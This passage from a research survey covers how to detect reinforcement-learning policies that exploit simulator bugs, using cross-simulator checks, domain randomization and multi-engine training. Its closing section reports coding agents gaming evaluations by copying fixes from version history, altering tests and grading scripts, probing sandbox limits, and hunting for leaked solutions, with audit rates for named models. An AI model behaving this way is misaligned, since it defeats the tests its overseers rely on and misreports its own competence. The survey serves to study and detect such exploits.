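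Apart from the cheetah, these are the best results anyone has reported for the third premise. A policy that exploits nothing would hardly ever lose points in so close a copy. But the copying violates the second premise, because Karten and colleagues require the translation to give the same rewards as the original for every sequence of actions. If a bug in the original awards points, a perfect translation awards them too, and an exploit of that bug passes all four levels. Running policies in both versions can expose only mistakes that the translation introduced, and only if a policy triggers them.

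The policies in these tests may have been too weak to find many gaps between the simulators. Those trained on Pokémon battles lost most of their games against a simple scripted opponent. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger policy reaches situations that weak or random play never does, and might reveal gaps that their tests missed.

### Driving tests in three simulators

Simulator flaws can cause false failures as well as false successes. Engineers who test self-driving software search for situations in which a car fails, but the simulator causes some of the failures they find. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, address this with a tool called MultiSim. They treat a failure as genuine if it occurs in all of their simulators, and as simulator-specific otherwise.

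One study tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera images in three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. A search program generated winding roads, changed them and kept the ones on which the car strayed furthest from its lane. The car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 meters from the center.

The networks had learned by imitating an automatic controller that knew the shape of the road. They were not rewarded for scoring well in a simulator, so their training gave them no incentive to exploit its bugs. The search program did have that incentive, because it earned points for failures, and a simulator's quirks could produce failures as easily as a weakness in the driving could.

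When the program searched for failures in one simulator, only 47% of those that Sorokin and colleagues selected for checking happened again in the other two. They counted a failure as repeated only if it occurred in all five reruns, because the same simulator can give different results for the same road.

MultiSim runs every road in two simulators during the search and favors roads on which the car fails in both by a similar amount. The failures it finds are then checked in the third simulator. On average, 70% passed that check, so a failure found in two simulators often does not recur in a third. The pass rate varied widely between pairs of simulators and between driving networks. With BeamNG and Donkey in the search, it was 99% for one network, 98% for another, and only about 26% for the third. With BeamNG and Udacity, it was 55% for the first network and 80% for the third.

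The three simulators aren't completely separate either. Udacity and Donkey both run on Unity, a commercial game engine, while BeamNG uses different physics in which the car's body can bend. When a run in Udacity confirms a failure found in both BeamNG and Donkey, the confirmation is not fully independent, because Udacity shares an engine with Donkey.

Sorokin and colleagues did not trace the causes of the disagreements, but they suspect differences between the simulated cars. The car in Udacity couldn't steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators, which might explain why so many failures occurred only in Udacity. If so, all three simulators could have calculated the motion correctly and still disagreed, because the test description specified the road but not the car's steering, and each simulator used its own. The researchers recommend that future test descriptions include the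 vehicle's characteristics.

In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane shortly before the road ended, which it didn't do in the other simulators. Sorokin and colleagues think differences in how the simulators draw the scene could be responsible.

The simulators disagreed more on some roads than on others. In a trial on 16 gentler roads, none of the networks failed in any simulator. The disagreements that MultiSim predicted were mostly on roads that fell between those the car clearly managed and those it clearly didn't. A program trained on the shapes of the roads could often predict whether two simulators would disagree, so the mismatch is partly systematic. A policy that only just succeeds in its own simulator is the most likely to fail in another, even if it exploits no bugs.

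Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, had tried an earlier method that they call digital siblings. They ran a separate search in each of two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, then ran each simulator's roads in the other and combined the results. For a group of similar roads on which the car fails with probability p₁ in one simulator and p₂ in the other, the combined score is

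p = p₁ × p₂.

The score is the product of the two failure rates, so it is zero if the car fails 90% of the time in one simulator and never in the other. It is useful for ranking roads but shouldn't be read as a failure rate, because a car that fails half the time in both simulators scores only a quarter.

Biagiola and colleagues had an outside standard, which MultiSim lacks. They compared their predictions with a *digital twin*, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle, in this case a one-sixteenth-scale model car. Earlier research had found that driving networks steered the simulated car and the physical one in statistically indistinguishable ways. The combined score predicted failures in the twin better than either simulator did alone, so agreement between two imperfect simulators gives information about a third system. MultiSim later used the same twin, Donkey, as an ordinary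 simulator rather than as a standard. When Sorokin and colleagues ran the digital siblings method in their own comparison, 65% of the failures it found passed the final check, close to MultiSim's 70%.

### When the policy needs a translator

Before one network could drive in all their simulators, Biagiola and colleagues had to give the roads the same colors and markings, set every simulator to 20 images a second, put the steering commands on a common scale and train the network on equal numbers of images from each simulator. The next section covers the effects of training in several simulators. In other fields the differences between simulators are larger, and a policy can't run in a second simulator until someone translates its inputs and actions.

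In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) studied agents that attack simulated computer networks. Organizations can use such agents to test their own defenses. Simulators of these networks describe the same kind of task with different lists of numbers and different sets of actions. Saika and colleagues trained policies in one simulator, CyberWheel, and ran them in others using three methods. The first matched inputs and actions by their position in the list. The second used a translator they wrote based on the usual stages of an attack. The third added a trained network that made the translated inputs from both simulators look statistically alike.

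| Connection | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions, for comparison | 0.2% | 0% |
| Matching by position | 13.5% | not reported |
| Written translator | 47.4% | 0% |
| Written translator and trained network | 45.2% | 100% |

In CyberBattleSim, the policy did almost nothing with only the written translator, because the same position in its input meant different things in the two simulators. With the added network, it won all 20 trials. A tester who had tried only the written translator would have seen a capable agent score zero and might have concluded that it had been exploiting bugs in CyberWheel.

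Scores can be hard to interpret even with translation. With the written translator, the policy won 99.1% of its games in CyberWheel and 47.4% in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues attribute this drop to reliance on details specific to CyberWheel, but they also describe NetSecGame's task as harder, which could account for part of it. The version with the trained network dropped less, from 60.5% to 45.2%, mainly because it was weaker in CyberWheel, so a small gap can come from a policy that is mediocre in both simulators.

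Mistakes in the connection can also be too subtle to make a policy fail outright. Singh found that the evaluation code released with the Robotic World Model supplied every joint command one time step late. The robot's simulated motion still looked reasonable, but the network's error in predicting one step ahead was 55% higher. Singh noticed only because the recorded data were physically inconsistent with the timing the code assumed.

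### What a drop in score identifies

A large drop in score from one simulator to the other shows only that the policy's score depended on something that differs between the two implementations. How much more suspicious this should make a tester depends mostly on how often policies that don't exploit bugs show a similar drop.

Suppose that a tester thinks one policy in ten exploits a bug, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that an exploiting policy's score drops 95% of the time. If honest policies drop half the time, as they well might between Bullet and MuJoCo, Bayes' rule gives

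odds after a drop = (1/9) × (0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.21,

which is a probability of about 17%. If honest policies drop only 2% of the time, the probability is about 84%. A very faithful translation could bring the rate for honest policies down that far, but exploiting policies would then rarely drop either. If both kinds of policy drop 2% of the time, the probability stays at 10% and the test has told the tester nothing.

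Running a policy that is known not to exploit bugs shows whether legitimate policies still work in the second simulator. Singh had such a policy, but the 2020 comparison of engines did not, so it had no baseline for judging its policies.

A sound policy can also reveal faults in the second simulator. Singh trained additional learned simulators on 6 million time steps generated in MuJoCo. One predicted MuJoCo's motion more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet the developers' walking policy, which almost never fell in MuJoCo, fell in 39% of trials in this more accurate simulator. Anyone checking the policy there would have raised a false alarm, and the simulator's accurate predictions would have made the alarm more convincing.

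Singh turned this into a test of simulators by running the developers' policy in 19 versions of the released simulator. Versions in which it walked better tended to produce better walking policies later, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). Ranking the versions by their prediction error eight steps ahead put them partly in reverse order. All 19 came from one original, so the test may measure only how much each differs from the simulator in which the trusted policy learned to walk. The test also requires a trusted policy, which the builders of a new environment may not have.

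Without one, somebody has to find the cause of the drop, as the speedrunners did when they traced the Mega Man failure to the recording's timing. Finding the cause can be slow, and Sorokin and colleagues left it out of their study because it would probably have meant debugging the simulators' code.

The absence of a drop in performance can also mislead. Singh damaged two copies of the released simulator by removing large parts of their networks. The policies trained in these copies never fell over in MuJoCo and ranked third and fourth out of nine on the original scoring rule, but they had learned to stand still. The rule rewarded a robot for staying upright even if it ignored every command to walk, both in training and in MuJoCo. Singh exposed the problem by instead scoring how closely the robot follows its commands. On this measure, standing still scores 0.069 and the developers' policy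 scores 0.942.

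## Domain randomization: varying one simulator or training in several

A policy trained with one value for the floor's friction and one for the robot's mass can come to depend on those values. Its score may fall in a second simulator even if it exploits no bug. Roboticists usually address this with domain randomization, in which the simulator draws new settings for each episode (one trial from start to finish) and the policy has to do well on average over them. This should make false alarms rarer when a tester later runs the policy elsewhere. If it also kept policies from exploiting bugs, there would be less need for a second implementation.

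### Drawing new settings for each episode

Write ξ for a full list of settings, such as masses, friction, delays in the motors and the colors that a camera sees. Let J(π, ξ) be the average score of policy π in the simulator with those settings. Ordinary training maximizes this score for one fixed list. Domain randomization maximizes

J(π) = E_ξ[J(π, ξ)],

where E_ξ stands for the average over the random draws of ξ.

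Suppose one gait earns 12 points on a floor with normal grip but 3 on a slippery one, while a steadier gait earns 10 and 9. Training only on the normal floor favors the first gait. If half the episodes take place on the slippery floor, the first gait averages 7.5 and the steadier one 9.5, so training favors the steadier one.

The settings normally stay fixed within an episode. In an example from Muratore and colleagues' review of randomized simulations, if the cubes in a stack changed size at every time step, they would lose contact or overlap, and the stack would move for no physical reason. Developers also have to choose the ranges. Wider ranges cover larger errors in the simulator, but according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they make learning harder and can make the policy more cautious.

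In 1995 Nick Jakobi and colleagues used an early form of domain randomization, adding random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. The same review calls this work arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Jakobi later proposed that even a very inaccurate simulation is good enough if controllers learn to work reliably in it. Later researchers varied the simulator's settings. Josh Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector for a grasping robot on many versions of a simulated scene, and Xue Bin Peng and colleagues (2018) varied physical properties to train a robot arm. OpenAI used the method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a cube. In 2019 it trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using software that widened the ranges of variation as the policy improved.

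Domain randomization is now routine. Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) used it in *HIGenNTO* to train a humanoid robot to sit on chairs and carry boxes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* to train a four-legged robot that climbs stairs, and *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it to train racing drones. All three projects then ran their policies on real machines. The table shows some of the settings they varied.

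| Setting | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Racing drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | 0.3 to 1.6 at rest, 0.3 to 1.2 when sliding | 0.5 to 1.5 | none |
| Mass | handled objects, 1 to 4 times normal | body parts, ±10%; load, ±1 kg | ±5% |
| Motors | joint positions off by up to 0.01 radians | strength, ±20% | thrust and torque, ±10% |
| Delay | none listed | up to 20 ms | up to 40 ms |

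Each setting stands for something developers don't know exactly about the real machine. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025), for example, varies ground friction to prepare the robot for different surfaces and motor delay to imitate the time signals take. Jayanti and colleagues also vary the sensor data, tilting the simulated depth images by up to five degrees and blanking out random rectangles because a real camera's images have holes in them. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which trains a robot hand to insert pegs and balance a ball, delays the hand's touch readings by up to a tenth of a second.

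*Pro-HOI* (2026) and *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) use the same ranges for friction and surface bounciness as the humanoid. Teams probably copy these ranges from each other, so the ranges may reflect convention more than measurements of a particular robot.

### Simulation optimization bias

Training can try only a limited sample of settings, so a policy can look better than it is because it happens to suit the sample. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. Let Ĵₙ(π) be the average score of policy π over n sampled settings. The bias is

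E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max E_ξ[J(π, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all the policies that training could produce. The left-hand term is the score that the best-looking policy gets on the sample, averaged over many samples. The right-hand term is the best average that any single policy can reach over the whole range. The difference is never negative, because the policy that is best over the whole range is always available, and training passes it over only for one that scores higher on the sample.

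Suppose there are two policies, each truly worth 10, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The better-looking policy shows 11 unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. On average it shows

0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 9 = 10.5,

although neither policy is worth more than 10. The bias is therefore 0.5. With ten such policies it would be almost 1, since at least one of them would nearly always be lucky. More samples reduce it: if each estimate averages four independent errors of this size, the bias for two policies falls to about 0.27.

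The bias itself is too hard to compute in practice, so Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity and use it to decide when to stop training:

1. Train a candidate policy on a sample of settings.
2. Draw several new samples. For each one, start from the candidate and train a reference policy that suits that sample.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference policy's own settings, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. The difference in score shows how much a policy can gain by adapting to a particular sample.
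4. Calculate an upper limit for the average difference at a chosen level of confidence. Stop if it is below a threshold set in advance. Otherwise repeat the procedure with more settings.

If the reference policies were the best possible for their samples, the expected difference would equal the bias plus the amount by which the candidate falls short of the best policy. Neither part can be negative, so a small total would mean that both are small. But real training can get stuck, and poor reference policies make the candidate look safer than it is. The procedure also takes a lot of computation because it trains several policies to deliver one.

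Muratore and colleagues tested the trained policies on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained with fixed settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomization worked in most cases. They did worse on the real cart than in simulation, which the researchers attributed partly to a worn plastic gear that the simulator didn't model.

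The estimator can't detect a bug that raises scores under every setting. Suppose a bug adds 5 points to both policies in the example, whatever the settings. The policy that looks better then averages 15.5 and the best achievable average is 15, so the bias is still 0.5. With enough samples, the bias would shrink toward zero, but the 5 points from the bug would remain. Muratore and colleagues state the assumption that the system where the policy will be used lies within the range of simulated settings, but a correct simulator may not correspond to any setting of a faulty one.

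### When an exploit survives

Every entry in the table of settings is a number that the simulator reads, and the code that uses those numbers is the same in every episode. Randomization therefore penalizes a strategy that needs particular numbers, but not one that exploits a bug that occurs with all of them.

Many exploits fall somewhere in between. Suppose an honest gait earns 10 points under every setting, and an exploit earns 30 where it works and nothing where it fails. If it works in a share q of the settings, it averages

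30 × q.

Training then favors the honest gait only if q is below one third. An exploit that fails in half of the episodes would still average 15, so training would favor it.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents probably found exploits at both ends of this scale. Box surfing relied on a rule that let agents push themselves along while off the ground, and changing the friction or the weight of the boxes would have left that rule in place. Hiders also removed a ramp by pushing it through a wall, but they had to push it into a corner "at just the right angle", as Dharna and colleagues describe it. Randomly varying the ramp's weight and the floor's friction might have made that trick too unreliable to be worth learning.

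This is a good reply to the claim that randomization can't stop bug exploitation, because a fault may be present in every episode and still be hard to trigger reliably. There is some evidence for this from the learned version of Doom, where moderate extra randomness made tricks less reliable and raised scores in the real game. But the researchers varied the learned game's own predictions, which is more like changing the physics itself than changing a robot's mass.

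Varying the settings that control the simulator's calculations may disrupt bugs better than varying physical ones. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines a fault that lowers the score instead of raising it. A robot puts an object down correctly, but the engine's contact solver, the code that works out the forces between touching bodies, sends it flying. The paper's tool, SIMUGUARD, records every physics step and flags objects that start to move faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It then repeats the same motor commands with one solver setting changed. If the object stays where the robot put it, the solver caused the failure. None of the three projects in the table lists a solver setting among those it varied, so their policies may have trained with the same solver behavior throughout.

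*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence from a robot that randomization reduces dependence on a simulator. The researchers trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, using either an ordinary neural network or a recurrent one, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. When trained with fixed simulator settings, the recurrent policies scored much higher in simulation but did no better on the robot. The researchers concluded that these policies had overfitted to the simulated physics.

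Siekmann and colleagues then varied 61 settings, including the damping of the joints, the weight of each part and the position of the pelvis's center of mass. They widened the range of a setting when they suspected its value was wrong and the robot's behavior seemed sensitive to it. They compared the policies in 40-second simulated trials on ten sets of randomly drawn settings. Recurrent policies trained with fixed settings stayed up for less than two seconds on average in four of the ten sets, while those trained with randomization lasted the full 40 seconds in all of them. Every recurrent policy trained with randomization also walked for at least 40 seconds on the real robot. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier policies had exploited a bug or only relied on the wrong weights and damping.

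It does point to a weakness in the reply. Siekmann and colleagues found that the recurrent policies' memory encoded the settings of the current episode, which helps a robot adapt to its own body. A policy that can recognize the settings could also use an exploit where it works and walk honestly elsewhere. In the example, it would average

30 × q + 10 × (1 − q),

which is more than 10 however rare the exploit is. If the exploit worked in only a tenth of the settings, the policy would average 12, while one that always tried the exploit would average 3. Siekmann and colleagues didn't observe a policy switching in this way, but wide ranges are a weaker protection against policies with memory than against those without.

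### PolySim: training in several engines

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varies the physics engine as well, training one policy for a humanoid robot in several engines at once. The policy learns to copy recorded human motions, and an attempt fails if the robot's average body position is ever more than half a meter off.

Each simulated robot runs in one engine, and the training program combines the experience from all of them. Software called the simulator router makes this possible and meets most of the fourth premise's requirements. It sets up the robot and its surroundings as similarly as each engine allows, puts the policy's inputs in the same order and format, and converts units and joint ranges so that an action means the same thing in every engine. The engines still calculate contact and motion differently, and Lei and colleagues want the policy to train on those differences.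 Using several engines adds little time if developers have enough processors. A training step with three engines took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for the slowest engine alone.

The main experiment used 14 motions and up to three engines for training: Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. The policies never trained in MuJoCo. The table shows how often they succeeded, with italics for engines a policy had trained in. Lei and colleagues did not randomize ordinary settings in this test.

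| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | MuJoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | *100%* | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | *95.7%* | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | *100%* | 10.0% |
| All three | *92.9%* | *100%* | 56.4% |

Training in all three engines raised success in MuJoCo by 52.8 percentage points over training in Isaac Sim alone, which is the gain Lei and colleagues highlight, but by only 6.4 points over training in Isaac Gym alone. Isaac Sim was the worst single engine to train in for that test. An extra engine didn't always help. Adding Isaac Sim to Genesis slightly lowered success in MuJoCo, although the same pair did much better in Isaac Gym than either engine alone.

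Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both come from NVIDIA and use the same physics engine, PhysX, but policies trained in one usually failed in the other. Cross-checking between two simulators can therefore produce many false alarms even when they share much of their physics code, and perhaps its bugs.

A smaller comparison, using a single motion, tested the limits of ordinary randomization more directly. Policies trained with randomized settings in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in MuJoCo only 10% of the time. Training in both engines without randomized settings gave the same 10%, but adding Genesis as a third engine raised it to 100%. So a policy can still depend on its engine despite randomized settings. The comparison doesn't show that any policy exploited a bug, since a policy that exploits no bug can also depend on how an engine handles contact.

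Training in the engines one after another worked much less well. It raised success by less than five points in two unseen engines and lowered it in two others, apparently because the policy forgot what it had learned earlier.

Lei and colleagues also ran policies on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and report that all of them worked without further training, but give no success rates or errors. These policies had also been trained with randomized settings, and the paper does not compare them on the robot with policies trained in a single engine. The trials therefore show that the method can produce a working controller, but not that the controller worked because of the additional engines.

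### What the error bound assumes

PolySim also comes with a mathematical argument. For any one engine, the difference between a policy's simulated and real scores is at most

C × Δ,

where Δ is the engine's largest error in predicting the next moment, over all situations and actions. The constant C depends on how much later rewards count and on how strongly small changes in the robot's state can affect its future score. Lei and colleagues then consider a weighted mixture of engines and conclude that it has a smaller gap than any single engine. This conclusion assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every engine in it.

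Whether that is true depends on where the engines are inaccurate. Suppose engine A's prediction of how far a box slides is off by 2 centimeters on smooth floors and exact on rough ones, while engine B's is exact on smooth floors and off by 2 centimeters on rough ones. In an equal mixture the average error is 1 centimeter on each floor, so the largest error is half that of either engine. If both engines are off by 2 centimeters on smooth floors, mixing them doesn't reduce the error there, even if A overshoots and B undershoots, because opposite errors don't cancel in Lei and colleagues' distance measure when the real motion is predictable. The bound therefore needs something close to the second premise, that the engines don't share their worst faults.

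The argument also relies on the best possible weights for the mixture, which nobody knows in advance. In the argument, the engine is chosen at random at every step, whereas in PolySim each robot stays in one engine. The argument also relies on a small change in the robot's state having only a small effect on its future score, which is doubtful for a robot about to fall.

### Checking in another engine before using the robot

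Many robotics teams train in one simulator and test in another before they risk the hardware. Of the common practices in robotics, this is the closest to cross-checking. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers trained a controller in Isaac Gym, ran each motion in MuJoCo, and tried only the motions that passed on the real robot. Their stated purpose was to catch unstable motions caused by how one simulator models contact and movement.

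A procedure like this can't show how many of its rejections are false alarms, because the rejected motions never reach the robot. This matters less to robot builders than to a tester looking for exploits, since a false alarm wastes some of the builders' training time, while a missed failure can break an expensive machine.

Published evidence that the check predicts real performance is mixed. Wu and colleagues trained policies for a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym and built a set of tests called RoboGauge in MuJoCo. They picked one policy that had done well in training but badly on the robot, and compared measurements from both simulators with those from the robot. MuJoCo was closer, with an average error of 0.056 for how well the robot followed speed commands, against 0.088 for Isaac Gym. Its error for the safety measures was about a third of Isaac Gym's. The comparison used only one policy,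 chosen for its poor transfer, so it can't show how well the check works in general.

Their tests of competing methods provide a rough comparison of rankings:

| Method | Score in MuJoCo | Real pushes survived, of 20 | Real stairs climbed, of 85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues' own | 0.67 | 18 | 85 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 | 18 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 | 24 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 | 12 |

The methods ranked in the same order in MuJoCo as in the push tests, and the best and worst methods in MuJoCo were also the best and worst on the stairs. Four methods are too few to establish much, and the two weakest had to follow slower speed commands in the simulated tests.

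In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) took on the harder task of ranking policies from late in training, when scores had leveled off. They trained the policies for a G1 humanoid in Isaac Gym, then ranked 13 of them in MuJoCo and on the robot. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.25, where 0 means no relation. The training scores correlated negatively with the ranking on the robot. Policies from the same stretch of training may differ very little, so a check could fail to rank them and still separate good policies from bad ones.

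For another five policies, Khor and Weng made the robot walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and imitated the disturbance in MuJoCo by pushing on the simulated robot's feet and ankles. The two rankings matched perfectly when the score was based on posture, joint movement and staying upright, but their correlation was −0.3 when it was based only on torso steadiness. The policies and simulators were the same both times, so how well the check predicts real performance depends on what the tester measures.

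Simulated and real results can agree much better than this. *H2RBench* (2026), a set of object-handling tests, found a correlation of 0.971 between success in simulation and success on a robot. But that simulation was built to match the real tasks, so it is a different kind of check from a second general-purpose engine. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that such agreement holds only for the policies and conditions in which it was measured. A policy can also pass a simulated test and then perform worse on the robot. *DeepInsight II* (2026) ran a motion on the hardware only after complete success in simulation, and the real robot still followed the motions less accurately than the simulated one had.

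An engine stops being an independent check once the policy has trained in it. The PolySim policy trained in all three training engines succeeded in 92.9% of attempts in Isaac Gym and 100% in Isaac Sim, but in only 56.4% in MuJoCo, where it had not trained. If Lei and colleagues had added MuJoCo to the training, the policy's score there would probably have risen, and they would have needed another engine for the test.

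Developers can make a check less reliable without training in it if they use its scores to choose a policy. Wu and colleagues trained each method three times and kept the policy with the highest MuJoCo score. That score is likely to be a little too high, as with the two policies worth 10. The effect of choosing among three is small, but it grows if a team keeps adjusting its training until a policy passes.

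## How coding agents have exploited their sandboxes

Coding environments consist of files, programs and a written task, so they have no physical parameters, such as friction or joint damping, to randomize. An agent usually exploits them by gaining access to something the builders meant to keep from it, such as the published solution or the grader. Whether a second environment would reveal this depends on which part is at fault and how the tester uses the second one.

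### The parts of a coding environment

Builders often start from a bug that the developers of a public software project have already fixed. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how it turns such fixes into environments for training Alibaba's Qwen models. The result has five parts:

- The *repository image* is a packaged copy of the project, set back to the moment before the fix, with the system software it needs.
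- The *task text* tells the agent what to do and usually comes from the original bug report.
- The *tools* let the agent read and edit files and run commands.
- The *tests* check whether the bug is gone. The project's developers usually wrote them along with the fix, and the agent may see all, some or none of them.
- The *grading script* runs the tests on the agent's finished work and returns a pass or a fail.

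Before accepting an environment, the Qwen Team checks that the grading script rejects the project without the original fix and accepts it with the fix. An environment can pass this check even if an agent can find the fix or change the script, or if the task text doesn't ask for what the tests measure.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses a much simpler environment, which makes the weak points easy to see. The agent gets a folder with a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. It can view, edit and run everything there. The agent isn't told that the researchers have held back 30% of the original test cases, up to ten.

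A tester can run the agent again in a second sandbox or give its finished program to a second grader. These two checks catch different exploits:

| Part at fault | What the agent does | Running the agent again elsewhere | Grading the finished work again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository image | Copies the published fix | Works if the second image has no leak | Doesn't work, because the copied fix is correct |
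| Tests or grading script | Alters them | Uncertain, because the agent may alter the second set too | Works if the agent can't reach the second grader |
| Visible tests | Handles only the cases it can see | Works if some of the new cases are hidden | Works if the second grader uses other cases |
| Task text | Satisfies the wording or the tests, but not the purpose | Rarely works | Works only if the second grader happens to check the purpose |

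### Solutions left in the version history

Software projects use version control, which stores every earlier state of the code. To build an environment, people usually copy the whole project and set it back to a date before the bug was fixed. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this doesn't delete the later changes. Unless the builders remove them, the environment still contains the fix, and an agent that finds it can copy it.

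This is a fault in the implementation, since the agent is supposed to get the project as it was before the fix. But a separately built environment can easily have the same fault if its builders use the same method. According to Gui, people first documented the leak on SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, and later on SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The second premise would have failed for many pairs of these benchmarks.

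Cross-checking works if somebody has cleaned the second environment's image. The software company Cursor audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the agent looked up the published fix in 57% of them and searched the version history in 9%. When Cursor blocked access to both the history and the internet, scores fell substantially.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison on a single task, building a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by downloading an existing description. The researchers then blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and the judges found it legitimate, so the task was still solvable but much harder without the download. In both cases, the second environment was a repaired copy of the first.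 The leak was almost the only difference between them, so false alarms were unlikely.

A repaired environment can still leak hidden tests. In another case from Luo and colleagues, a repair blocked access to the version history, and the original exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

The same researchers, from the data company Scale AI, also measured how many benchmark passes agents hadn't earned. They audited 3,810 passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. A program marked suspicious signs, such as use of the version history, and a language model judged whether the agent had earned its pass. A second language model then challenged the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed how the agent had bypassed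 the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the bypass was relevant to its grade.

The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro. For each model, the table gives the share of tasks on which at least one passing run was a violation.

| Model | Tasks | Share with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
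| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the recent fall in cheating came from agents taking solutions from the version history less often. Luo and colleagues don't credit this to better behavior, because the runs didn't all allow the same access to the history and the internet, so some of the newer models may have had no leaked solutions to use. The newer models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the fall. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 still cheated on 67%.

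The judging seems reasonably sound, but the evidence for this is limited. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automatic judges' labels matched theirs on all 31. The other eight were probably harder to judge.

### Searching for a leak that isn't there

Removing the leak doesn't stop agents from looking for it. In November 2026, Gui reported an experiment with nine models on 20 tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. The tasks came from three large projects, the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the programming toolkit LLVM. Each model tried each task three times in a sandbox with no internet access, no later changes in the version history and no permission to edit files. The agents could only study the code and propose a fix, and there was no hidden solution for them to find.

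Gui therefore counted attempts and rated them by severity. Searching version control for later changes was low severity, searching parts of its storage that engineers rarely open was high, and scanning the rest of the disk or probing the limits of the sandbox was critical. Gui treated ordinary browsing of the history and remembering a fix from training as honest work.

Nearly every model made such attempts, and more models tended to make them on harder tasks. The only two tasks without any attempts were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label for an image format. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, triggered a flag on only one of the 20 tasks. It had inspected the installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui considers normal engineering. Some of the other models' flagged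 actions may be equally innocent, since someone working on Linux code has good reasons to look at installed system files. The experiment left out the GPT and Qwen models for technical reasons.

Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked solutions. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine anyone's training.

In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash tried to download the published fix, then searched the repository for later changes, and finally worked out a fix on its own. Because its score didn't depend on a leak, the model would probably have done just as well in a second sealed sandbox, so comparing the two scores would miss its attempts to find the published fix.

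### Tests and graders within the agent's reach

If the grading code is in the same sandbox as the agent, the agent may be able to change how the code calculates or reports the score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish this from a related weakness in environments where agents train machine-learning models, which is that an agent can also raise its score by using the test data during training. Their benchmark starts each run in a fresh workspace and records which files the agent changes and opens, so they can measure the two separately.

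In cross-checking, an altered grader has no effect on a second grader that runs somewhere else, but a model trained on the test answers would still do well if the second grader used the same test data.

In June 2026, the Qwen Team published an analysis of how often its Qwen-Turbo model exploited the sandbox in training tasks, and how often it passed the tasks when it did. The team had already removed later changes from the version history and turned off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then checked the commands, edits and file accesses in each run.

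| Behavior | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Altering the grading machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Altering tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up fixes outside the sandbox | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

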